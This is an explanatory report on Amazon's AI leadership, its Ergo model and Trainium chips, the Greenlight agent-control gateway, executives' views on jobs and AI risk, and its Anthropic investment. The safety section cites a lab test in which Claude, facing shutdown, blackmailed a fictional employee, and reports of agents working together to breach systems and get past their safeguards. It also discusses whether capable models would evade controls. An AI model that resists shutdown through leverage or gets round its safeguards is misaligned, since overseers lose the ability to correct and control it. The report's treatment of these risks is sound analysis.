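# Amazon's leaders on generative AI and the company's investment in Anthropic

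## Who leads AI at Amazon and what the company builds

Amazon is an American technology company that Jeff Bezos founded in 1994 as an online bookshop. Most of its sales come from retail, but much of its profit comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and software over the internet. AWS is also the center of Amazon's work on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or video on request.

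Amazon has three roles in generative AI. It develops its own models, with the Nova family dating from 2024 and Ergo from December 2026. It sells computing power to AI companies and other businesses, partly on Trainium chips, which it designs itself. It also invests in other developers, notably Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Herrera (2026) writes in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value to the AI industry has been as a host of data centers. The company expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026.

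Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral alongside Amazon's own, so AWS earns money whichever model a customer picks, as Stan (2026) points out in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. Amazon therefore hosts Anthropic's models and competes with them, while also holding a stake in the company.

### The line of command

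Bezos ran Amazon until July 2021, when he became executive chair and Andy Jassy took over as chief executive. Jassy had joined in 1997 and had led AWS since it began. He brought back Adam Selipsky, an early AWS executive who had left in 2016 to run the software company Tableau, to replace him at AWS. Selipsky stepped down in June 2024, and Matt Garman took over. Garman first came to Amazon as an intern in 2005 and later ran AWS's sales and marketing.

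Garman and Peter DeSantis split responsibility for AI under Jassy. Garman sells the computing power and runs Bedrock. DeSantis, an Amazon veteran who built much of AWS's infrastructure, oversees the models and chip design and reports to Jassy, not Garman. Jassy is responsible for the investments.

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | Founder and executive chair | Executive chair from July 2021 |
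| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon | From July 2021 |
| Matt Garman | Chief executive of AWS | From June 2024 |
| Swami Sivasubramanian | Vice president for agentic AI at AWS | From March 2025 |
| Peter DeSantis | Senior vice president for foundational AI, custom chips and quantum computing | From December 2025 |
| Pieter Abbeel | Head of Frontier Model Research | From December 2025 |
| Adam Selipsky | Chief executive of AWS | 2021 to June 2024; left |
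| Rohit Prasad | Head of the Artificial General Intelligence organization | 2023 to the end of 2025; left |
| David Luan | Head of the San Francisco AGI lab | December 2024 to February 2026; left |

### Selipsky and the charge of lateness

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to all its cloud customers. AWS had nothing comparable. It announced Bedrock in April 2023 and opened the service to all customers that September. Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Stability AI, along with Amazon's own Titan models. In November, AWS introduced Amazon Q, an assistant that answers employees' questions about their company's documents and helps programmers with code. AWS's growth slowed to about 12% over the same year, and many commentators concluded that the largest cloud company had missed the start of generative AI.

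Selipsky answered that the start hardly mattered, comparing the field to a ten-kilometer race in which the runners had taken three steps. He also argued that no single model would suit every job, so customers would want a choice of models and the freedom to switch. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. At re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference, Selipsky told customers that the episode showed the danger of a cloud provider that depends on one model company.

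He was right about the marketplace. TMTPost's *Agent抢了模型和芯片的风头*, a Chinese account of the December 2026 re:Invent conference, reports that Bedrock had more than 300,000 customers by that month and that Fortune 500 companies were using it nearly seven times as much as a year before. Altman appeared on stage at the conference, and Albertson (2026), in *Agents at the center*, reports that Bedrock now offers OpenAI's GPT-6.

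The race analogy holds up less well for Amazon's own models. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Stan, three and a half years after ChatGPT, DeSantis conceded that they "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. Even *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* (Hof, 2026), a friendly review of the December launches, acknowledged that people had "sometimes correctly" seen Amazon as falling behind. A company can prosper by selling other companies' models, but it then depends on suppliers who can sell elsewhere, which is a version of the problem Selipsky warned his customers about.

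### Sivasubramanian, Bedrock and the advisory committee

Swami Sivasubramanian, then responsible for AWS's databases, analytics and machine learning, presented Bedrock in April 2023. He had become known at Amazon for his work on databases, and he treated models in much the same way, as parts that customers should be able to swap without rebuilding the rest of their software.

His organization also built the controls that AWS sells as responsible AI tools. The main one is Guardrails, which AWS previewed in November 2023. A customer lists forbidden subjects and kinds of harmful content, and Guardrails screens both the user's request and the model's reply, whichever company made the model. It can also remove personal data. A later addition, automated reasoning checks, translates a company's written policy into logical rules and tests whether a model's answer is consistent with them. In March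 2025 Garman gave Sivasubramanian a new group for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Guardrails and the reasoning checks work on text, but any harm from agents comes mainly from their actions.

In April 2022 the Department of Commerce appointed Sivasubramanian to a three-year term on the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president and the federal office that coordinates AI policy. It covers American competitiveness, research, the workforce, safety, rights and accountability. Its members came from universities, civil society and companies, including Google.

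In its first report, in May 2023, the committee urged the government to promote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, in public bodies and private companies. It also asked for a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers, better labor statistics on AI's effects, and for the White House to fill vacant AI posts. Little of this would have constrained Amazon, and some of it, such as publicly funded computing, could bring business to a cloud company. The committee wrote as a body, so its advice does not show Sivasubramanian's own opinions.

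### The Artificial General Intelligence organization

While AWS built the marketplace, Jassy set up a separate group to build Amazon's own large models. In the summer of 2023 he put Rohit Prasad, until then the head scientist of the voice assistant Alexa, in charge of it. The group was named Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI, the usual term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The group's first major product was the Nova family of models, which Jassy introduced in December 2024.

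Amazon built the group partly by hiring teams from startups. In June 2024 it hired David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, and several of his colleagues from Adept, the AI agent company he co-founded, and licensed Adept's technology. Two months later it made a similar deal with the robotics company Covariant, through which Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, joined Amazon. Luan opened an AGI lab in San Francisco that December to work on agents.

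The arrangement lasted about a year. In December 2025 Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving and merged the AGI organization with the chip designers and the quantum computing group under DeSantis. Abbeel took over research on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Putting chips and models under one person makes engineering sense because each can then be designed around the other.

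Luan left in February 2026, and Amazon closed his lab in July (PCWPlus.hu, *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*). About 80 people had worked there (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*). On July 23, Amazon confirmed wider cuts in the AGI unit to KIRO 7 News but would not give a number (KIRO 7 News, 2026, *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group*).

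Amazon also wound down most of the Nova line. Business Insider broke the news, and Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, lists the models affected as Premier and Omni, both from the top of the range, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel. Staff called the models' new status "keep the lights on", meaning that existing customers keep their support while development moves elsewhere. In MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026), a spokesperson said that Amazon's range changes with customers' needs. That explanation understates the change, since Amazon dropped most of a flagship family within two years of its launch. It moved the people and computing power to Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research, and to a single new model.

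### Ergo and the chips it runs on

DeSantis opened his part of re:Invent on December 1, 2026, by saying roughly, "We haven't released a model in a year." According to TMTPost, he admitted that the silence had become awkward. He then presented Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It is Amazon's first open-weight model, which means that anyone can download those numbers, run the model and alter it. Bezos promoted it in an X post that Herrera quotes: "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products."

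Running Ergo privately takes a lot of hardware, because at one byte per parameter the weights alone fill 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip holds. Amazon has also tuned the model for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily companies could run it elsewhere at first. Many will presumably rent it from AWS, at $1 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3 per million output tokens.

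Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo on twelve benchmarks, three of its own and nine public. Ergo beats every other open-weight model in the comparison on all three Amazon benchmarks, but on only one of the public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open-weight models on the other eight. Amazon considers its own tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. But the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, and a model built by Amazon may simply suit that kind of work. Ergo's lead over other American open-weight models is firmer, since it holds on every coding benchmark in the set.

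Ergo trails the best closed models by more than DeSantis suggested when he described it onstage as slightly behind. On the internal software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On very long tasks, it scored 20.5%, compared with 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo does beat both companies' previous generation of models on these tests.

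Ergo's stronger selling points are its price and speed. On the software test, it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. According to Amazon's figures in TMTPost, Ergo was three and a half times as fast as Opus 5.5 at about a tenth of the cost. Amazon's own numbers support the assessment of Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester, who told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone."

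Some of the speed comes from a new chip system, Trainium3SR. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights and stored context again. Decoding speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip can read from memory. A type of memory called SRAM is very fast, but it takes up a lot of chip space that prefill and training need for arithmetic. Amazon left Trainium3 unchanged and paired it with a separate SRAM chip that takes over part of the decoding. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on ordinary Trainium3 and 2,200 on the new system.

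The next generation, Trainium4, should enter service in the second half of 2027. Trainium already handles most customer use of Bedrock, but Amazon still buys from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Garman plans to install another two million Nvidia processors over the next two years.

### Agents as customers, and Greenlight

In his keynote, Garman treated AI agents as a class of customer. His own phrase, in Albertson, was "an important new customer that we're listening closely to," though some reports called them AWS's number one customer. Agents use a cloud differently from people. They send dozens of database queries at once and need a computer within milliseconds, whereas a person would be content to wait thirty seconds. AWS is redesigning its networks and databases for that traffic.

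Garman said a lack of trust holds customers back. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that, by Garman's calculation, an agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task, so an agent that catches and repairs its own mistakes will do better. Still, few companies would let software move money with a chance of success near 37%.

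AWS's remedy is Greenlight, a service released in preview at the conference. Pogorelec (2026) explains how it works in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. An agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and its owners decide what to open. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures and records. Greenlight then checks the rules with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what follows from them. This check finds rules that conflict and ways the agent could reach things it should not. Before staff approve a rule, they see which past actions it would have blocked. After approval, a gateway outside the agent checks every tool call, and the agent cannot edit or bypass it.

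CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) gives the example of a shop that caps refunds at $200. A customer persuades the shop's agent to refund $201. To pay it, the agent has to send the payment system a request that includes the amount, and the request passes through the gateway. The gateway's rule only compares that amount with the $200 cap, so it blocks the payment even though the customer persuaded the language model.

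If the customer instead asks for two refunds of $150, a rule about single payments would allow both, so the company needs a rule about the total. Greenlight can enforce one because its rules can refer to earlier events in a task. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) cites the analyst Frank Dickson, who considers this one of the real advances over older gatekeepers, including AWS's own. Another is that Greenlight checks every possible sequence of an agent's tool calls, while ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought of.

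But somebody still has to think of the rule about totals. Dickson's main reservation is that logic can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The proofs also assume that the tools report correctly, so if an identity check wrongly reports a customer as verified, Greenlight will proceed. And a refund cap is about the easiest rule a company could write. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the same article, gives the harder example of an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers, which a person would have to interpret before any gateway could enforce it.

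## What Amazon's leaders say about AI, jobs and danger

Jassy, Bezos and Garman all expect AI to change almost every business, and Amazon makes money if they are right. They disagree about whether the spending on AI is a bubble and what AI will do to office jobs. They mostly agree with each other about AI's dangers, but Anthropic's leaders worry more than they do about AI systems escaping human control.

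### Jassy's case for starting over

Jassy expects AI to reinvent every customer experience, including the ones that already work well. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, which Amazon excerpted on its website, he argues that adding a little AI to an existing product is only a start, and that companies have to redesign the product from scratch. Teams resist because they must keep the old version running meanwhile. His example is Alexa, which had 600 million devices in use when Amazon replaced the software behind it. Customers now talk to the new version twice as much. In October 2026, he said on The a16z Show, a venture capital firm's podcast, that companies that settle for gradual improvement will fall behind in three to five years. 虎嗅's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) is a Chinese write-up of that conversation.

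Jassy's most striking evidence is Mantle, the engine that runs the models inside Bedrock. Six engineers built it in 76 days with Kiro, AWS's coding agent. He says the job would normally take 40 people about a year. By that estimate, the work fell from about 40 person-years to about 1.25, a 32-fold reduction.

But Jassy's figure of 40 is an estimate for a project that nobody ran, and he describes the six as very skilled. They also worked apart from the team that kept the old engine going, and small expert teams often work faster than large ones even without AI. Still, if the old way needed only a third of the work he supposes, the saving would be about tenfold.

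Andy Jassy said on a podcast that he has told his own children, both in their twenties, that "you can't run away from it and you can't wish it away," referring to AI (Fore, 2026, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can’t run away from AI*). Neither is a developer, but both have built applications with AI. He also warned against letting AI do one's thinking, and said AI-written prose tends to read as "not quite right" because the pieces do not fit together.

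### Bezos's case that models are discoveries

In December 2023 Bezos told the podcaster Lex Fridman that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are closer to discoveries than to inventions. He said the telescope was an invention, but the moons of Jupiter that it revealed were a discovery. Similarly, developers train a model and then find out what it can do, and they are repeatedly surprised. Bezos said people already have ways to wipe themselves out, and he thought AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

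The telescope comparison is good, but it does not support the optimism. If developers cannot tell in advance what a model will be able to do, some of the surprises could be bad.

Three years later he argued that text alone can teach a model only so much. At a Semafor conference in November 2026, he said he would still be a terrible gymnast after reading a thousand books on gymnastics. He also said that if Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists were locked in a room and asked for a toaster oven, they would probably have no idea where to begin, because engineering works at a different level of detail from theory. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* (宇航猿, 2026) reports the talk.

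Bezos is acting on this view through Prometheus, a startup of about 250 people that he runs with the physicist Vik Bajaj. Manufacturers guard their production data, so Prometheus trains its models largely on simulated physics. According to Bezos, its system takes 12 hours to produce designs for valves, radios and analog chips that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months.

Outsiders cannot check that yet, since Prometheus has no public product or release date. In one internal test, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system in a single sentence to redesign it, and it produced nearly the same pair of stacked rotors. But NASA's design is public, so it may have been in the system's training data. Bezos's argument is also weaker than it seems, because coding models already learn partly by writing programs and testing whether they run, which is closer to practicing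 gymnastics than to reading about it. The harder problem for an AI engineer may be finding somewhere to practice, and simulation is a reasonable solution.

### Is the spending a bubble?

In the part of his letter that Amazon published separately, Jassy answers three questions from the public debate: whether AI is over-hyped, whether there is a bubble, and whether the returns will be attractive. His answers, "at least for Amazon," are "no, no, and yes."

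He defended them on the podcast with figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026). Three years into generative AI, AWS was earning more than $25 billion a year from it, whereas AWS as a whole was earning about $60 million a year three years after it started. Customers had taken all of its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and a good part for 2028. Amazon has to start data center buildings two years ahead, but they last thirty years. It orders the servers only months ahead, they usually pay for themselves in three years, and most customers sign five-year contracts. If demand fell, Amazon could stop buying servers and keep the buildings.

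At Italian Tech Week in Turin in October 2025, Bezos called the AI boom an industrial bubble, and he meant that partly as praise. He said that in the excitement, investors fund good and bad ideas alike and many lose their money, but the useful inventions survive. He compared the bubble to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which ruined many companies but still produced life-saving drugs.

Jassy and Bezos could both be right, since a supplier with signed contracts can do well while its industry overspends. But the value of those contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. Jassy compares demand to a barbell. A handful of AI labs at one end use more computing power than he has ever seen anyone use, and ordinary companies at the other end automate things like customer service. The everyday business software in the middle has hardly begun to use AI, because running a model still costs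 about ten times too much. Amazon's bookings therefore depend heavily on the labs. The labs pay partly with investors' money, and investors would stop supplying it if the bubble Bezos describes burst.

### Does AI cut jobs?

In a June 2025 memo to staff about AI agents, Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that he expected the net effect over the next few years to "reduce our total corporate workforce." He has since become blunter. *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that at Harvard Business School in September 2026 he predicted "agents doing a lot of jobs that humans are doing today," though he also expected new kinds of work. A month later, he said on the podcast that Amazon would keep growing without adding people at the old rate.

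Garman is more optimistic. In 2025 he called replacing junior staff with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard." He defended the remark in June 2026 in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, arguing that junior staff cost the least, have no bad habits to unlearn and take readily to new tools. He added that a company that stops hiring them will later have no experienced staff. The interviewer raised Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Garman replied that half of white-collar jobs may change, which is different from disappearing. He gave the example of people who calculated by hand, who learned to use computers after spreadsheets ended that work.

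Garman's argument about future experienced staff is his best, and it gives Amazon a reason of its own to keep hiring. His spreadsheet comparison is weaker because it depends on people having time to retrain, and he says that companies may have 20 months to prepare for AI, compared with the 20 years they had to get used to the cloud. He also argues that if half of all jobs vanished, the economy would collapse, and AI with it. But Amodei's forecast was about entry-level office jobs, a much smaller share of employment.

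Bezos goes further than Garman. In June 2026, according to 宇航猿, he predicted a labor shortage. He reasoned that if inventing something costs a tenth of what it used to, people will find at least ten times as many things worth inventing. He said families would need only one income and nobody would have to work overtime.

If each invention takes a tenth of the work and people attempt ten times as many, the total amount of work stays the same. A labor shortage would require the number of inventions attempted to grow more than tenfold. By Jassy's figures for Mantle, Amazon would have to take on 32 times as many such projects to keep the same number of engineers busy, and Jassy does not plan to do that. If Prometheus works as Bezos describes, demand would have to grow even more to offset the engineering work it saves.

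Amazon's layoffs fit Jassy's forecast best. The company cut 14,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to AllMind's *What Andy Jassy's shareholder letter tells us about his vision*. Together, these cuts removed more than 8% of the corporate workforce in four months. Smaller cuts to the AGI unit followed in July.

But the company did not say at the time that AI was doing the work of the people it dismissed. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, announced both rounds of layoffs and said they were meant to remove layers of management and give people more ownership of their work. In her October announcement, she also mentioned AI as a reason Amazon had to move faster. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture and were not really driven by money or AI, at least for the moment.

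There are reasons to believe him. Amazon cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and early 2023, before AI agents could do much office work, so AI isn't needed to explain a cut of this size. The savings also couldn't pay for the data centers. Even if each job cost Amazon $300,000 a year, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $9 billion a year, about 4% of its capital spending for 2026.

However, CNBC looked at state filings covering about 4,700 of the October cuts and found that nearly 40% were engineering jobs, and AI had advanced most in coding. But Amazon employs so many engineers that the share would have been high anyway. The timing also fits the memo, which came four months before the first round of cuts, and a company that expects to need fewer people has reason to start early.

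Garman's 11,000 interns and graduates do little to offset the losses, since interns leave when their placements end. Amazon's programmers are a better example for him, because their jobs changed as he said they would. In June 2024 he said that most developers might stop writing code within two years, and two years later he judged that Amazon had come close. The developers who remain spend their time directing agents and deciding what to build.

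Amazon offers training for everyone else. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) describes producing 100,000 lines of code with AI and sets out a $2.5 billion plan to prepare at least 50 million people for future work. That is at most $50 a person, which might cover an online course but would not retrain a laid-off engineer.

Garman and Bezos could still be right, because they are talking about the whole economy and Amazon's payroll is a tiny part of it. People who lose jobs at Amazon may find work at companies that AI made possible. For Amazon's own offices, Jassy's forecast is the best guide, since he decides how many people the company employs.

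### Will one model dominate?

"There is not one tool to rule the world," Jassy said at Harvard. He expects six to eight models to compete, some better than others at particular things and all offering a useful mix of intelligence, cost, access control and safety. He said most of the advanced applications already use several models. Garman agrees, and Forward Future, an AI newsletter that interviewed him, describes AWS as betting on specialized models.

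Jassy had used this number in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that he expected only about six to eight models to underlie almost all generative AI tools, because each would cost billions of dollars to build. The number was then a reason for ordinary companies to rent models through Bedrock, since so few could afford to build one. By 2026 he was using it to show that customers would have plenty of choice.

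In a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The reasoning is that good models help build better ones, so a lead grows.

Amazon's own model is evidence for both views. Ergo's test results suggest that a rich company that falls behind can at least reach where the leaders recently were, but Amazon's model is still far behind them on very long tasks. A buyer can probably choose among half a dozen models on price for sorting customer emails, but has far fewer options for an agent that works alone for days.

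Amazon has an interest in Jassy being right. Bedrock sells access to a choice of models, and a single dominant developer could sell directly to customers or dictate terms to AWS. If that developer were Anthropic, Amazon's stake would offset some of the loss.

### Which dangers count?

In the October interview, as 虎嗅 summarizes it, Jassy ranked cybersecurity as the most urgent AI danger, ahead of stranger scenarios such as AI destroying humanity. Models now find large numbers of software flaws that people had missed, and attackers can use these models too. He thinks companies will be defenseless unless their own agents can fix code and deploy it within minutes.

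Selipsky raised a narrower concern when he introduced Amazon Q in 2023. He noted that many companies had banned ChatGPT for fear of leaking their data, and he presented Q as the assistant they could safely allow.

Garman, who has the most developed position, holds that trust and security decide whether companies let agents do real work. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, reports that he made them central to his plans at re:Invent. Jassy puts more weight on price as the obstacle. Unclear goals may be another, since Garman told Platformer that most early AI projects disappointed because nobody had decided what they were for.

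Garman set out his view of safety in a blog post on November 23, 2026. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, quotes its main principle, which is to build systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them." Garman argued that an agent should have at most its user's permissions, and often far fewer. He also said developers should attack their own controls to find weak points and monitor their models continuously. He would keep the kill switch as a last resort, like a car's emergency brake. He complained that "hype" about safety distracts from this work.

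There are good reasons for this approach. People can limit what a model can reach without settling what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Greenlight's refund cap works the same way whether a criminal has tricked the agent or the agent has gone wrong by itself.

Anthropic's leaders also worry about hackers and other misuse, but they give more weight to the possibility that a model will pursue aims nobody gave it. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Bezos made a similar point about discoveries, but Amodei draws the opposite lesson, that training can produce motives nobody intended or can easily see. In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he cited a laboratory test in which Claude, facing shutdown, sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee.

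The two sides disagree about whether controls will hold against a very capable model. Unlike a car, which does not look for ways around its brakes, such a model might look for ways around its controls. Bensinger mentions reports from earlier in 2026 of groups of agents that worked together to breach computer systems and get past their safeguards. Jassy's own argument strengthens this concern, because a model that finds flaws people missed can find them in the software meant to contain it. The danger he emphasizes therefore overlaps a good deal with the one he sets aside. AWS's controls also apply to agents that customers have deployed, so they do little about a new model inside the lab training it, where staff may give it wide access before anyone knows what it can do.

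By September 2026, several large AI companies were calling for slower development, and Amazon had not joined them, according to 财联社's *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026). In Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that labs should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, and added, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety."

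Jassy's remarks in October give two reasons for that position. He said that if the United States stops building data centers, China will take the lead and set the rules. He also said that if attackers already have models that find flaws, defenders need better ones quickly. The second reason is stronger, because a pause would not take existing models away from the people misusing them. But it is a weaker argument for rushing to build the next generation, which will also find flaws for attackers. Amazon also sells the computing power that a slowdown would leave idle. Still, in June 2026 Jassy warned US officials about a model made by Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns.

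## The Anthropic investment: terms, purpose and antitrust review

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had paid $18 billion for its stake in Anthropic, and it may pay up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the debate over the deal is mostly about whether Amazon can influence Anthropic without them, because it supplies so much of the company's money and computing power.

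### The first $8 billion

In September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It first bought a $1.25 billion convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions, and then a second note for $2.75 billion in March 2024. Many of the terms are known from *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator.

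In return, Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider and agreed to build and run future models on Amazon's chips, including Trainium. It promised AWS customers long-term access to its models through Bedrock and licensed them for Amazon's own products. None of these arrangements was exclusive, so Anthropic could still rent computers from other companies and sell its models through them. According to press reports cited in the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Anthropic also committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount Amazon was investing.

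Amazon pledged another $4 billion in November 2024, and Anthropic made AWS its main partner for training as well. Training a new model uses a huge number of chips for months, so this was a much bigger test of Trainium than answering customers' questions. Amazon paid in stages. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing an Amazon filing, lists $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion planned for the fourth, so the total paid stayed below $8 billion for most of that year.

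Amazon got no seat on Anthropic's board. Its notes convert only into non-voting preferred stock, whose financial rights rank ahead of those of ordinary shares. Amazon did get the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. The CMA removed the details from its published decision at the companies' request.

### How the notes gained value

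A convertible loan can become worth far more than the amount lent. For example, a bakery might borrow $100 from a lender who can convert the debt into shares at $1 each. If the shares reach $10, the lender can convert the loan into 100 shares worth $1,000. If they fall to 50 cents, the lender can ask for the $100 back instead, provided the bakery can still pay.

Amazon's notes convert into Anthropic stock at about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, according to *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026 at $70 to $78. At $78, each dollar Amazon lent would bring shares worth about $37 at the lower conversion price and about $15 at the higher one.

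In its quarterly filing, Amazon (2026) valued its holding in Anthropic at $74.2 billion on March 31, 2026, made up of $32.0 billion of preferred stock and $42.2 billion of notes. The value of the notes is an estimate that allows for how hard they are to sell. By June 30 the total had reportedly reached $190.4 billion. New investment accounted for $10 billion of the increase. The rest came from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which investors put at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in its next funding round, Series H.

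These gains make Amazon's profits hard to interpret. While Amazon holds a note, reported profit excludes any rise in the note's value. When the note becomes stock, Amazon records the accumulated gain as profit, along with any later increases in the stock's price. In the first quarter of 2026, conversions added $4.5 billion and a higher share price added $12.3 billion, making up the $16.8 billion Anthropic gain that Amazon (2026) announced with its results. For the second quarter, Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from Anthropic.

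A large gain on Anthropic can also make Amazon's profit look weaker a year later. Amazon's profit fell 2.4% in the third quarter, although AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion Anthropic gain in the year-earlier quarter. When the Anthropic notes that Amazon holds rise in value, Amazon records a gain and Anthropic records a loss, because its debt has grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments.

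### The April 2026 deal and the total paid

In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years, including Trainium chips up to the fourth generation. It also secured up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026.

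The $20 billion depends on commercial milestones that Amazon has to meet. According to Amazon, none of the money was available at first. As Amazon delivers computing capacity, Anthropic gains the option to draw cash in exchange for new convertible notes, or for ordinary shares once it is on the stock market. The money therefore becomes available at about the time Anthropic has to start paying for the new capacity.

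Amazon could also use up to $5 billion of the same allowance to buy shares in a later funding round. EconoTimes, citing Amazon's second-quarter filing, reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in the Series H round, leaving $15 billion available.

| Period | Amazon's payment | Form | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to March 2024 | $4 billion | Convertible notes | $4 billion |
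| November 2024 to the end of 2025 | $4 billion | Convertible notes | $8 billion |
| April 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock | $13 billion |
| Series H round, by June 30, 2026 | $5 billion | Non-voting preferred stock | $18 billion |
| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | Notes or shares | Up to $33 billion |

Published totals for Amazon's investment differ because some include only the $8 billion of notes, some add only the April payment, and others include money that Anthropic may never draw. The best figure for what Amazon had paid by June 30 is $18 billion. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus also gives a more exact figure for the AWS commitment, at least $110 billion from May 2026 through April 2036.

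The notes limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic's capitalization. Ehsan reports that Amazon would hold 1.92 billion shares after the public offering and receive another 1.56 billion later, as the cap allows. At $78 a share, the two blocks would be worth $271.8 billion, about 9% of Amazon's market value. The cap limits only how much Amazon can hold at once, not its total gain. Ehsan cites an outside estimate that a price of $83 a share would value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon's two blocks would be close to a fifth of them.

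### What each company wanted

Amazon needed a large customer for its Trainium chips. New AI chips are hard to sell because developers have to adapt their software to them, and few want to go first. Anthropic now uses more than a million Trainium2 chips. Jassy said in the April announcement that Anthropic's ten-year commitment "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon." Amazon also needed a leading model for Bedrock while its own models were behind. More than 100,000 customers now run Claude on Bedrock.

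The arrangement also limits Amazon's risk. The FTC staff quote a document in which an unnamed cloud company reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its AI partner ran out of money. That company may or may not be Amazon, but the same reasoning applies to AWS, which had already sold nearly all its capacity for 2027.

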